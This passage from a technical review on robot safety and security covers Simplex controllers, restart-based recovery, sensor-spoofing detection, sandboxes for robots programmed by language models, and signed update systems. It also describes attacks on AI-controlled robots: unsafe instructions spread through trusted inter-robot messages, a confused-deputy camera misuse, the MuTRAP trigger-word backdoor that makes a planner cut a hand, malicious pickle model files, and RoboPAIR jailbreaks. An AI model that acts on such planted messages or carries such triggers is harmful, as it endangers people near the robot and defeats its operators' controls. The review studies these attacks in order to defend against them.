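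Jäger and colleagues tested Simplex on an urban navigation robot in a scenario where it delivered parcels on a pavement. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. They gave it two simple controllers, a slow one that could recover from larger deviations and a faster one that recovered sooner. They first simulated 4,000 runs with idealised physics, reversing the untrusted controller's steering for 3 seconds in each. The decision module looked ahead only one control cycle (0.05 seconds), and the robot stayed within the limit in every run.

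The same setting failed badly on the real robot, which strayed by up to 11.4 metres. Looking ahead 0.5 seconds reduced the worst deviation to 1.11 metres, with three violations in 129 takeovers. Looking ahead 0.75 seconds reduced it to 0.68 metres, with no violations in 70 takeovers. Even if the violation rate had stayed at three in 129, 70 takeovers would pass without a violation about one time in five, so the smaller deviations are better evidence of improvement than the absence of violations. The mathematical guarantee had left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motor response. Jäger and colleagues compensated by trial and error, which led to earlier takeovers.

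In a last test, the module looked 0.6 seconds ahead and supervised a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. On three laps of an urban track, the robot stayed within 41 centimetres of its path, and the simple controllers took over only briefly. This suggests that the supervision rarely interferes with a decent controller, but it is weak evidence of how the module would handle a hostile one. Each monitoring decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and at most 4.1 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond control cycle.

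### Restarting from clean memory

Simplex limits what compromised software can do but leaves it in place. Another approach removes it by regularly restarting the computer from a clean copy of its software. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, assumed that an attacker could gain full control, including root access, soon after each restart. They relied on the physical machine's inertia, which means that even such an attacker needs time to do damage.

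One design stores the software in read-only memory and adds a simple timer on separate hardware. When the timer runs out, it restarts the main processor. After a restart, all network and debugging ports stay closed at first, so the freshly loaded software is still trustworthy. Meanwhile, a safety controller keeps the machine stable while another program calculates how long the machine could survive under an attacker's control. That program sets the timer accordingly, and the timer ignores further changes until the next restart. Once the timer is set, the ports open and normal operation resumes.

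The chosen time must ensure that, even under hostile control, the machine cannot reach a dangerous state before the next restart is complete and ends up in a state from which the safety controller can recover. If no such time exists, the ports stay closed and the safety controller moves the machine further from danger. Abdi and colleagues built a prototype for a laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse heating system, and tested it with emulated attacks. They note that restarts hardly affect a slow process like heating but affect an aircraft much more.

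As a rough example, suppose a delivery robot stands in a yard 50 metres from a road, can drive at 5.8 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and takes 3 seconds to restart. In about 7 seconds, an attacker could drive it too close to the road to stop in time, so it could work for only 4 seconds between restarts. A hardware speed cap of 1 m/s would extend this to about 47 seconds. On a pavement 1 metre from the kerb, even a robot with this cap could be driven too close to stop in 0.75 seconds, before a restart could finish, so the safety controller would never hand over control.

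Restarting can be dangerous for a machine that has to balance. *FIRED* (2017) reports that a quadcopter crashed very often when its flight computer simply rebooted. The remedy was to restore a snapshot of the running system, taken after the sensors had been calibrated. The snapshot can carry a signature, which lets the drone check it for tampering.

A restart also removes harmful changes only from software loaded from protected memory. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026) examined cFS, a software framework for satellites. cFS replays start-up scripts from writable storage and can restore programs' saved data without independent checks, so a compromised program can return after every reset. Many robots also keep programs, maps and settings in writable storage so that they can be updated. Making that storage read-only would stop harmful software from using it to survive a restart, but would prevent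 those updates.

Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) argue in *Chameleon* that reboots take too long and that simple fallbacks leave the task unfinished. Their system divides a vehicle's software into compartments and trains a small neural network to imitate each one. When a detector finds that an attacker has exploited a memory error, the system replaces the affected compartment with its network, which does the same job but is unlikely to have the same flaw. They tested this on four simulated and three real vehicles. Under attack, the vehicles ended up 7.8 metres from their destinations on average, compared with 48.2 metres for an earlier method that replaced the compartment's output with a default value. The protection slowed the software by 8.5 per cent.

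An error of 7.8 metres counted as a success because the threshold was 10 metres, and the vehicles missed by 5.4 metres even without an attack. An error that large may be acceptable for a drone over a field, but it would put a pavement robot in the road. The learned replacement also lacks a simple controller's main advantage, that engineers can verify it. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the detector works and that the attacker has no root access, but UniPwn gave root access to anyone within Bluetooth range.

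### Falsified sensor data

A limit that depends on the surroundings is only as reliable as the sensors that measure them. If an attacker makes the laser scanner report 10 metres of clear space when there is only 1 metre, the speed ceiling in the braking example rises from 1.8 to 6.1 m/s, and the safety controller allows a collision. Desai and colleagues assumed accurate estimates of the drone's state, and Abdi and colleagues say that their guarantee fails if an attacker jams the sensors.

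A robot can detect some false data by comparing its sensor readings with the motion its commands should produce. In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017) used a small wheeled robot that got its position from an indoor positioning system, wheel encoders and a laser scanner. Their program predicted the robot's next position from its last position and the motor commands. It did this under several hypotheses, each assuming a different sensor was reliable, and accepted the one that best explained the readings. If the other sensors disagreed with the prediction, the program flagged them as under attack. If all the sensors agreed with each other but not with the commands, it flagged interference with the motors.

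This method can work even when two of the three sensors give the same false reading, which would defeat a majority vote. In 20 runs, 11 of them with attacks, the program had a false-alarm rate of 0.86 per cent and a missed-attack rate of 0.97 per cent. It took an average of 0.35 seconds to detect an attack on a sensor and 0.61 seconds to detect one on the motors. An attacker could escape detection only by keeping position errors below 2 centimetres and changes in speed below 6 millimetres per second.

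These are good results for a slow laboratory robot, but the delays matter on a faster one. If the robot in the braking example relied on this detector, the extra 0.35 seconds of delay would lower its speed ceiling from 1.8 to 1.3 m/s. The false-alarm rates appear to count individual control cycles. At ten cycles a second, a rate of 0.86 per cent would mean a false alarm about every 12 seconds, and a robot that stopped each time would make little progress. The method also needs a planner and at least one sensor that the attacker hasn't compromised, so it doesn't protect against the purchased navigation program unless the detector runs elsewhere.

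Guo and colleagues left the response to an attack for later work. *SpecGuard* (2024) responds to attacks with a recovery controller that takes over when a detector raises an alarm and returns control to the original controller once the attack has subsided. In a second version, the recovery controller drives the vehicle all the time, which avoids switching between controllers but requires replacing the original one.

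A designer can also make the data harder to falsify by using different kinds of sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends the Simplex idea from control to perception, argues that different algorithms or sensors share fewer design faults than copies of the same component. An attacker who dazzles a laser scanner may not be able to fool an ultrasonic sensor at the same time. The safest rule is to act on whichever sensor reports the nearest obstacle, but the robot then slows down for every false reading from either sensor.

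A fixed speed cap avoids most of this problem, since it needs only the wheel speed. In the example with the falsified scanner, an additional cap of 2 m/s would have kept the robot from reaching 6.1 m/s. The robot would still have hit the obstacle, but with about a ninth of the energy.

### Shared computers and writable settings

An attacker with root access can switch off a monitor that runs on the same computer as the untrusted software, much as researchers removed the movement limits of the cheaper Unitree G1. To prevent this, Nesti and colleagues use a hypervisor that gives the monitor its own memory, processor cores and devices. Several of them work for Accelerat, the company that makes the hypervisor.

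The isolation takes up hardware and adds delay. The rover's monitor and its supporting software used two processor cores, and each device had to belong to one side of the boundary or the other. Passing a message across the boundary and back usually took less than 10 microseconds. In another test, in which the neural network balanced an inverted pendulum, a full exchange including the network's calculation took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. If an answer comes too late, the monitor can switch to the simple controller, so delays reduce performance before they reduce safety.

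The rover's monitor ran under a stripped-down Linux with ROS 2, which Nesti and colleagues chose for its ready-made scanner and motor drivers. This made the monitor larger than it sounds and far from the small, fully testable checker that Anderson's panel wanted. A separate safety controller comes closer to that and leaves the main computer's cores free, but it adds weight and cost. It can also interpret less sensor data, so it has to use simpler, lower limits.

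Separate hardware doesn't help if the attacker can change its settings. Technicians need to adjust speed limits and protective zones when a robot moves to a new site, and doing so over the network saves them a visit. An attacker with the technician's password could raise the limit from 0.5 to 3 m/s, and the safety controller would then enforce the higher limit. Attackers have already reached an industrial plant's safety controller over a network.

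The usual solution is to require someone at the robot to turn a key or press a button before its settings can change. A less strict version allows remote changes that tighten the limits, but not ones that loosen them. An attacker could then only slow the robot down or stop it, which is a nuisance in a warehouse but can be dangerous on a road crossing. Under either version, fleet operators who find the limits too low have to visit every robot to raise them, so they may set them too high from the start. A fixed upper bound in the motor driver, which no setting can exceed, would limit the damage if they do.

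### Harm within the limits

A hospital robot can hand a patient the wrong medicine slowly, gently and in the right place. Its kinetic energy is then low and its safety margin h is large, so the decision module does not switch. Lowering the limits makes no difference, because the right and the wrong medicine require the same movement.

Preventing this requires a check on the task. For example, a drawer could stay locked until a separate scanner has matched the barcode on the package to the one on the patient's wristband, or until a nurse has confirmed the delivery. The scanner and lock should not take commands from the robot's main computer, for the same reason that a safety controller should not. This check adds some seconds and staff time to each delivery, and it fails if someone has mislabeled the package. For robots controlled by language models, checks on the robot's plans address the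 same problem more broadly, but they have to interpret what the robot is about to do.

Other robots need a dangerous amount of force to do their job. A care robot that lifts a 70 kg patient has to push up with about 700 newtons, and could injure the patient by applying the same force to the chest. A force limit low enough to prevent that injury would leave the robot too weak to lift the patient. The designer can instead allow the high force only at very low speed and only while a carer holds down a switch wired to the safety controller. This means the robot can't lift anyone without a carer beside it.

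## Tests on robots programmed by AI models

In many newer robots, an AI model turns a request such as "cut the apple" into actions. The model works out these actions anew for each request, so nobody can review them in advance, and engineers have to build a sandbox that can contain instructions they haven't seen. How the sandbox can restrict the robot depends on whether the model chooses skills, writes code or outputs motion directly.

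### Skills, code and direct motion

In the simplest arrangement, a language model chooses among fixed skills that engineers have written. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes how a model turns a request about an apple into a plan: find the apple, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, grab it, and cut. The robot's own software performs each step. A sandbox can restrict the model to these skills, so a robot with no throwing skill can't throw the knife. But if the cutting skill accepts any object, the model can name a hand instead of an apple, unless another rule limits what the robot may cut.

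A model can also write code that the robot runs. Code can repeat movements, make calculations and react to what the cameras show, which makes the robot much more flexible. The code can also try to read files, contact the internet or open the port to the motors. A sandbox can block all of these and let the code call only permitted robot functions.

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motion directly, for example the next position of each joint. A sandbox can block the process that runs the model from accessing files and the network. But the model outputs a stream of numbers, with no separate program or plan to inspect. The robot's control software therefore has to check each action, using limits on speed, force and position or a control barrier function.

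### HexaShell's restricted process

In *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model controls robot arms by writing Python. It looks at the camera images, writes a few lines of code, reads the result and writes the next few. Its code can call 14 basic functions for moving the arms, locating objects and checking the robot's state.

The code runs in a separate worker process. After loading the libraries it needs, the worker gives up most of its permissions through two Linux kernel features, Landlock and seccomp. Landlock limits it to a few read-only folders and one workspace, and blocks ordinary internet connections. Seccomp prevents it from opening other kinds of network connection, starting programs or interfering with other processes. The worker has no access to the arms or cameras. When the code calls a robot function, the worker forwards the call to a host process,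 which controls the hardware and sends back the result.

The worker also restricts which Python libraries the code may import, but Gao and colleagues don't count this as part of the boundary. That is sensible, because code can often get around restrictions inside Python, whereas the kernel's restrictions apply whatever the code does. As with a container, a flaw in the shared kernel could still defeat the sandbox. The host must also handle every forwarded call safely, including malformed ones.

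Permitted calls can still cause violent motion. The system normally interrupts a movement that meets resistance, but the code can switch this off for tasks such as pressing a button. In one simulated task, the arm worked reliably when the code lowered it to a height of 80 centimetres. At 79 centimetres, it pried its own closed gripper open and swung violently aside in 6 of 10 runs. The sandbox allowed both heights because they were valid arguments to a permitted function.

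On real robot arms, a separate service plans each movement, checks it for collisions and blocks it if the check fails. The service runs outside the sandbox so that the model's code can't change it. A second AI model monitors each attempt. It once stopped the robot before any movement because a person appeared in a wrist camera's view, which Gao and colleagues say may have been a false alarm.

The robots completed 76 of 90 attempts at nine real tasks. The experiments tested how well the general functions work, whether they transfer to other robots, and how much written guidance helps. They did not test deliberate attacks on the sandbox. The models that wrote the code were trying to do their tasks, so the results are weak evidence about code written to escape the sandbox.

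These tests are better evidence that designers can choose inspectable code without making a robot less capable. On the simulated benchmark LIBERO-PRO, HexaShell succeeded in 78.3 per cent of attempts without task-specific guidance, compared with 53 per cent for the best vision-language-action model on the benchmark's leaderboard. Gao and colleagues ran their own evaluation, and the simulation paused while the model was processing. Such pauses are practical for a robot arm at a table but not for a robot that is balancing or crossing a road.

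### TAMPAgent's gateway

The household robots in *TAMPAgent* (Mishra, Degirmenci and colleagues, 2026) have an additional check between the model's code and the motors. The system comes from Nvidia and the Georgia Institute of Technology. Its agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, works in a container without administrative rights. It can read but not change its instructions, and can write only to a scratch folder.

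The container's firewall blocks the agent's access to the robot, its cameras and the rest of the local network. The only local service the agent can reach is a gateway, which checks the address and content of every request against a list of permitted calls. The list has 87 entries in simulation and 77 on the real robot. The gateway also removes any credentials the agent has added, so the agent can't pose as another service. On the real robot, when no session is active, the gateway refuses every call that would change something, except the one that stops the robot.

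A permitted call is not enough to move the robot. Each movement goes through these steps:

1. The agent lists the objects it can see, guesses where any hidden ones are, and commits to a plan.
2. A conventional planning program turns the next step into conditions, for instance that the grasp is stable and the arm's path is free of collisions.
3. The agent calls tools that search for a grasp and a path that satisfy these conditions. The planning tools sign the paths they produce.
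4. When the tools have confirmed every condition, the planning program issues a permit for that step.
5. The robot's interface carries out the movement if the permit and the signature are valid.

The agent can propose plans and state its guesses, but it can't write sensor readings, declare a movement feasible or change a safety threshold. This design is closer to Anderson's reference monitor than HexaShell is, although the checking software includes large vision and planning programs that nobody could test completely.

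The setup, as described, also has two gaps. First, the firewall leaves the public internet open so that the agent can reach its AI model. This would not stop the agent from sending camera images to a stranger's server or fetching instructions from one. Allowing connections only to the model's provider would close most of this gap. Second, on the real robot, the agent itself reports whether the hand is holding something after a grasp. If the report is wrong, the planning program may check the next movement without accounting for the object the robot is carrying.

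Mishra and colleagues tested whether their method helps an agent search for hidden objects, plan around obstacles and use fewer tokens. They did not deliberately attack the container or the gateway in any of these tests. They also tested a second agent with the same model, container, gateway and tools, but no planning program and no permits, which helps separate the effect of the boundary from that of the permits. Each agent made 20 attempts at each of five simulated tasks with obstacles. The second agent dropped an object or wrecked the scene 20 times, compared with 9 times for TAMPAgent.

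The container and gateway alone therefore did not prevent accidents, and the permits may have prevented about half of them. Another way to prevent accidents is to have a second AI agent review the first one's sequences of calls before the robot moves. An agent reviewed in this way had 11 accidents. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their checks protect "geometric feasibility but not the agent's interpretation of the task". Like motion limits, these checks would let a hospital robot hand over the wrong medicine.

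### Messages from trusted robots

A boundary around each robot can also fail when robots instruct one another. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues simulated teams in which a language model controls each robot and the robots coordinate through messages in ordinary language. The attacker could talk to only one robot and had no access to its software.

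The teams had to patrol a warehouse without leaving their assigned zones, work in a hospital without misusing their cameras, or escort a robot with dangerous cargo. The safety rules were in each model's standing instructions, and nothing outside the model enforced them. The attacker first persuaded the entry robot to accept an invented team protocol and pass it on. Once other robots had confirmed the protocol, the attack moved on to forbidden actions.

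The entry robot directly triggered 320 of the 832 unsafe events in the simulations, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the other 512 (61.5 per cent). The influence had passed through at least three links between robots in 44.2 per cent of the events, and through at least five in 10.3 per cent.

Suppose every robot in the hospital has a sound sandbox and checks the signature on each message. One robot needs its camera, so its sandbox permits the camera. An attacker persuades the AI model in another robot to send the first robot a message saying that the new protocol requires a recording in a patient's room. The signature is valid because the message comes from the other robot. The first robot's model accepts the message and switches on the camera. Every check has worked correctly, but the attacker has used the first robot's permissions without contacting it. Computer scientists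 call a program that an attacker tricks in this way a confused deputy.

Unlike the AI-driven worms, such an attack also copies no software, so a filter for copied programs would not detect it. Huang and colleagues counted unsafe actions rather than newly affected robots, and their procedure could try a robot again if it did not comply at first, so the ratio of 512 forwarded events to 320 direct ones is not a reproduction number.

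More capable models did not solve the problem. GPT-5.1 had a perfect security score when the team tested it with known attack prompts, but on the warehouse patrol it carried out 77 per cent of the attacker's instructions that it had accepted. Its score for spreading the attack was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, not far below the 0.69 of the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. This score gives extra weight to violations that spread through several robots, so it is not the share of robots affected.

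A limit enforced outside the model might have stopped some of these violations. If a separate controller kept each warehouse robot in its zone, no message could make the robot leave. The designer could also replace free text with fixed fields, such as position and task status, which would leave much less room for persuasive messages but make the team less flexible. Huang and colleagues tested neither and ran the experiments only in simulation.

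### A backdoor in the planner

An attacker who has helped to train the model does not need to persuade it. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a robot's task planner, which behaved normally until an instruction contained a trigger word. DeGeurin reports that the team, from Binghamton University in New York, presented the attack and a defence against it at the robotics conference IROS in 2026.

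The attack uses a common way of adapting a large language model to a particular robot. The model stays unchanged on a server. Training produces a small set of numbers, called a soft prompt, that the robot sends with every request to steer the model's answers. An attacker who supplies the training data or runs the training can hide the backdoor in these numbers without touching the robot or the server.

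In every trial in a simulated household, the nonsense word "herical" made the planner produce the steps for cutting a person's hand. Without a trigger, the planner still had a high success rate, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the backdoor. Al Nahian and colleagues used up to 20 triggers at once, because many existing defences look for a single word with an unusually strong link to one output.

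Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, describes a physical demonstration with props. When the team added the letters "CF" to a command, a wheeled robot made the cutting motion on a model hand instead of a plastic apple. An attacker would have to get the trigger into a command, perhaps by saying it within range of the robot's microphone. But the harmful plan uses the same skills as the harmless one (finding a knife, grabbing it and cutting), so a sandbox that permits those skills would not block it.

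### Harmful code in model files

A soft prompt contains only numbers, but some model files can also contain executable code. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to save models, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object. These instructions can include calls to other functions on the computer. A program that opens a malicious file may therefore run the attacker's code before the model makes any decisions, so neither the model's refusals nor a check of its plans would stop that code.

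The sandbox around a model's output may not help either. HexaShell's vision model, which outlines objects, runs outside the restricted worker. If someone replaced that model's file with a malicious one in a format that can carry code, the code would run outside the sandbox with the vision service's permissions.

Formats such as safetensors avoid this by storing only numbers and a description of their layout. A maker that has to use an older file can open and convert it in a sandbox with no access to the network or the motors. A valid signature on the file identifies its publisher but doesn't prove that the contents are harmless. A safe format also would not stop a backdoor like MuTRAP, which is stored in the numbers themselves.

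### Checking plans before the robot acts

The Binghamton team's defence puts a second language model between the planner and the robot. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes an example plan in which the robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. Many harmless steps may separate these actions, and no single step looks like poisoning.

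PROTEA first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from its description of the room. The judging model then examines the plan one step at a time. If it finds a step safe, another call to a language model predicts how the step would change the room, for instance that the cup would contain bleach, and the system stores the prediction for the next decision. If a step looks malicious, the robot stops.

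To test this, the team started with 750 everyday plans from a household simulator and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. Some were obvious, such as putting paper on a stove and switching the stove on. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the parts of the attack.

Altaweel and colleagues compared PROTEA with a simpler judge that sees the whole plan and the whole room at once. With all six language models they tried, at least 90 per cent of the plans that the simpler judge flagged were harmful. The number of harmful plans it caught depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Phi-4 missed a large share, while GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini and GPT-OSS-120B missed fewer. Model size did not explain the difference. All six models are now at least a year old, so current ones may do better.

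According to Patel, Shiqi Zhang of the Binghamton team called the full defence "reasonably accurate", and the university's announcement gave no detection rate.

A judge whose alarms are 90 per cent correct in a test will be far less reliable in a home, where attacks are rare. Suppose half the plans in a test are malicious, and the judge flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Then 90 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only one plan in 1,000 is malicious in daily use, fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. An owner who gets a false alarm for every tenth request will probably switch the judge off.

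PROTEA also assumes that the judging model is trustworthy and that its description of the room is correct. If both models come from the same supplier, one attacker might be able to plant a backdoor in both. And if a camera error causes bleach to be listed as water, nothing in the description will show the judging model that the plan is dangerous.

Other plan checkers compare plans with explicit rules. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tested several of them alongside a new method, RuleGraph. On a benchmark of purely harmful instructions, every defence scored above 80 per cent, because a robot can get full marks by refusing everything. On a second benchmark, Compound, where refusing everything did not work, the older methods completed only 16 to 20 per cent of tasks correctly and let some attacks through. RuleGraph completed 83.51 per cent and blocked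 every attack on both benchmarks.

One of the older methods, RoboGuard, has a language model write safety rules in formal logic and then checks the plan against them. Every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard passed because the language model had written a wrong rule. Formal checking offers little protection when the rules come from a model that makes mistakes. RuleGraph's perfect record is encouraging, but it comes from tests on a fixed set of instructions, and an attacker who knew the method could look for new instructions that get past it.

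### Refusal, plan checks and outside enforcement

| Barrier | What it judges | What can defeat it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The request | Clever wording, trusted messages, a backdoor | Huang and colleagues; Al Nahian and colleagues |
| Plan check | The steps and their likely effects | A wrong rule, a wrong description of the room, a compromised judge | Altaweel and colleagues; *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* |
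| Enforcement outside the model | Each call or movement | A flaw in the enforcing software, harm done through permitted movements | Gao and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues, both without deliberate attacks |

The strongest case is against relying on models to refuse harmful requests, because attackers have repeatedly overcome these refusals. In 2024 RoboPAIR, an automated attack by Robey and colleagues, got language models to command harmful robot actions by rewording the requests. Refusal still has few drawbacks and may deter casual misuse, so there is no reason to remove it.

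Of these barriers, only plan checks have measured results against harmful plans made up entirely of permitted skills. Unlike a speed limit, a plan check can detect that the object under the knife is a hand. But most plan checks rely on language models, so their errors are hard to predict, and a clever attacker may find them before testers do.

Enforcement outside the model is the most promising barrier against a persuaded or backdoored model because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The evidence for this comes mainly from its design. A more direct test, like the one on Boeing's rebuilt helicopter, would let testers write any code they liked inside HexaShell's worker or TAMPAgent's container and try to move the robot without a valid call or permit.

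A vision-language-action model usually produces no written plan to check. A language model that needs a second to check a step is also far too slow for motion commands that arrive every 20 milliseconds. The language model could still check the original instruction, but if that instruction is harmless and the vision-language-action model has a backdoor, only the limits on the robot's motion remain as a safeguard.

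## Update systems and the record of their use

Speed limits, permission files and AI models all reach a robot as software or settings, so an update can replace any of them. Owners need updates to repair flaws that would otherwise remain for as long as the robot is in use. But whoever controls the update channel can change every robot in a fleet at once, without needing a worm to spread between them. Closing the channel would block repairs as well as attackers, so the practical question is who must approve new software before a robot accepts it.

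### What an update can change

Robots receive several kinds of updates, and makers do not protect them equally well.

| What changes | Possible harm | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and operating system | Control of everything on that computer | The strongest; many makers sign it |
| Programs and downloaded apps | Misuse of every permission the program has | Signatures or app-store checks, of varying quality |
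| AI model weights | A backdoor that ordinary testing misses | Often only a check for damaged files |
| Maps | A missing staircase or no-go zone | Often none beyond a login |
| Task programs | Wrong movements, theft of files | Weak, because owners write their own |
| Safety settings | A higher speed cap, a smaller stop zone | A password, or a key or button at the robot |

The last column is a rough guide based on general practice and the attacks on particular products, not on a survey of makers. Even the top of the table has exceptions, such as the window cleaner whose update service accepted unsigned test data.

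Robot makers tend to guard code more carefully than data. This distinction makes little sense, because a map that omits a staircase can wreck a robot just as bad motor firmware can. Requiring all code and data to be signed is awkward, though, because owners draw maps and write task programs themselves and would need their own signing keys.

### Checks on the robot

Secure boot checks the software each time the robot starts. A small program in the processor's permanent memory runs first, checks the maker's signature on the next program, the boot loader, and starts it only if the signature is valid. The boot loader checks the operating system's kernel in the same way, and the kernel may then check other programs.

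To sign a program, the maker computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and processes the hash with a private key to produce a signature. The robot checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes a single bit of the program, the hash changes and the old signature is no longer valid.

Secure boot would help against the hidden program that Makris warned about, which blocks new firmware on an infected Unitree robot. If that program had altered a checked file, the robot would detect the change at the next restart. But secure boot doesn't protect against flaws in genuine programs, so UniPwn would have worked on a robot that had it, and an attacker nearby could have repeated the attack after every restart. The checks also often don't cover maps and settings, which the robot must be able to change.

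With signed updates, the robot makes the same kind of check before it installs anything. This blocks firmware the maker didn't sign, but not the maker's old versions. Suppose version 13 repairs a known flaw in version 12. Version 12 still has a valid signature, so an attacker can offer it to the robot as an update and then exploit the flaw. To prevent this rollback attack, the robot keeps a counter in protected memory that can only go up, and refuses any version numbered below the counter.

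Updates also fail by accident, so many devices can store two copies of their software. The robot runs from copy A while it writes the new version to copy B, then restarts from B. If B does not start, or does not report within a set time that it is working, the robot automatically returns to A. This test usually checks little else, so it would pass software that starts normally but makes the robot brake late, as well as harmful software that reports that it is working.

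The counter can stop the robot from going back to the second copy. A robot that raises the counter as soon as it installs version 13 can't return to version 12 if 13 fails. It therefore has to wait to raise the counter until 13 has run properly for a while, and until then an attacker can still bring back version 12.

The last check is whether the robot can safely install the update now. Uptane, a standard for updating road vehicles, recommends installing only in safe conditions, such as when the vehicle is parked. A delivery robot could wait until it reaches its charger, and a legged robot could sit down first. The safety controller should confirm that the robot is stationary, because compromised main software could report a moving robot as parked. Waiting also leaves robots exposed to the flaw for longer. If 10,000 robots reach their chargers an average of 8 hours after a repair is released,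 the delay adds about 3,300 robot-days of exposure (a robot-day is one robot exposed for one day).

### What a stolen key is worth

All of these checks assume that only the maker can sign. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, examined the update systems of their day and found that the theft of one trusted key was usually fatal. On a robot fleet with a single signing key, the attack would go like this:

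1. The attacker steals the key, signs a harmful program and gives it a higher version number than the current one.
2. The attacker puts it on the maker's server, or intercepts the robots' requests and answers them.
3. Every robot finds a valid signature and a higher number, and installs the program.
4. The maker tries to replace the key, but the robots can't distinguish a message signed by the maker from one signed by the thief. The harmful program may also have deleted the maker's key from the robots.

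Something close to the fourth step happened in 2008, when an attacker broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of Linux. The project sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, which the attacker might have had. Around the same time, an attacker got harmful packages signed at Red Hat, another Linux supplier, apparently without obtaining the key. Samuel and colleagues treat this as equivalent to stealing the key, because the effect on the computer that receives the package is the same.

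Now suppose robots require signatures from any two of three keys. A thief with one key gets as far as the third step, where the robots count only one valid signature and refuse. The maker can use the other two keys to sign a new list that leaves out the stolen one. If each key has an independent chance p of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least two is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 5 per cent, that is about 0.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single key.

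The improvement depends on the keys being independent. Three keys stored on one server offer little more protection than one, as do three keys held by employees who approve whatever the build system sends them. The scheme also protects against accidental loss, because a maker that loses one of its three keys can still update its robots, while losing an only key would end updates permanently.

Samuel and colleagues built these ideas into The Update Framework (TUF), which also divides the signing among four roles. As TUF's *Roles and metadata* explains, the root role lists each role's trusted keys and how many of them must sign. The targets role signs the hash and size of each file that a device may install. The snapshot role signs a list of which versions belong together. At short intervals, the timestamp role confirms which snapshot is the latest, usually by signing automatically with a key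 kept on an online server.

The timestamp prevents a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps sending the robot an old but genuine answer so that it never learns of a fix. Each signed file has an expiry date, so a robot that receives only expired files can tell that something is wrong. The next table shows what an attacker gains if they can answer the robots' requests and have stolen enough keys to sign for a given role.

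| Stolen role | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new updates until another role's file expires |
| Timestamp and snapshot | The same, and combine files from different releases |
| Targets | Nothing yet |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install harmful software |
| Root | Everything, by naming new keys for the other roles |

The targets keys matter more in practice than they appear to in the table. Makers that automate the timestamp and snapshot roles keep those keys on connected servers, where an attacker may well get them too. The targets and root keys should therefore be kept offline.

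### Uptane's two repositories

Uptane adapts this scheme to vehicles, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. It uses two servers, called repositories, with separate keys. People control the Image repository, which stores all the genuine software and changes rarely. The Director repository, which is mostly automatic, looks up each vehicle in a database, selects a software version for every computer on board, and signs these instructions on demand. The vehicle's main update computer, the Primary, accepts a file only if both repositories list the same length and hash for it.

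The Director is more exposed than the Image repository because its keys have to be online. An attacker who takes it over can make vehicles install the wrong genuine file, such as an old version or one for a different motor, but not new harmful software. A release counter and a list of compatible hardware, both signed at the Image repository, prevent this. The standard recommends both but doesn't require them.

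Small computers that can't run all the checks may do a partial one, which covers only the Director's signed instruction. On a robot, a small computer often drives the motors, so the part that can do the most physical harm might get the weakest check. An attacker would need both the Director's signing key and control of the Primary to exploit this. A robot maker could avoid the problem by choosing a motor controller powerful enough for the full check.

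Uptane does not address physical tampering or malware that gets into a package before the maker approves it. It will deliver a malicious file if both of its repositories list that file.

### A staged rollout to 10,000 robots

A maker can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few robots first. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 gets an update in four stages on successive days:

| Day | Share of fleet | Robots updated so far | Robots still waiting |
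|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 2 | 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 100% | 10,000 | 0 |

If a staged update to 10,000 robots is harmful and the maker notices during the first day, it has reached only 100 of them. But if the update is an urgent repair, 9,900 robots go without it on the first day, 9,000 on the second and 5,000 on the third, for a total of 23,900 robot-days of exposure. Stopping a worm outbreak with R = 3 requires repairing more than two thirds of the fleet, which would not happen until day 4.

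The maker can shorten the stages for urgent repairs. Sending the update to 1 per cent of robots for four hours and then to the rest leaves only 1,650 robot-days of exposure, but it catches only faults that appear within those four hours.

Rare faults can still get through the early stages. If a fault stops one robot in 1,000 on the first day, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the first 100 robots will show it, and about a 63 per cent chance with 1,000 robots. An attacker can avoid detection in the early stages by writing code that does nothing for a week. Staging is therefore a poor defence against a patient attacker, though it works well against accidents. An attacker who controls the maker's server can also skip the stages if that server decides when each robot gets the update. Having the robots enforce a waiting period themselves would prevent this, but would also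 delay every urgent repair.

### Four ways to restrict updates

Makers and owners can restrict updates much more tightly than this.

| Restriction | Attacks it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No updates after sale | Harmful updates from anyone, if the storage really is read-only | Every flaw the robot had when sold, permanently |
| Physical presence required | Remote takeover of many robots through the update channel | Tampering by anyone who can touch the robot; known flaws until somebody visits |
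| Manufacturer's signature only | Strangers' software and altered files | A stolen key, a dishonest employee, the maker's own mistakes; flaws the maker won't repair |
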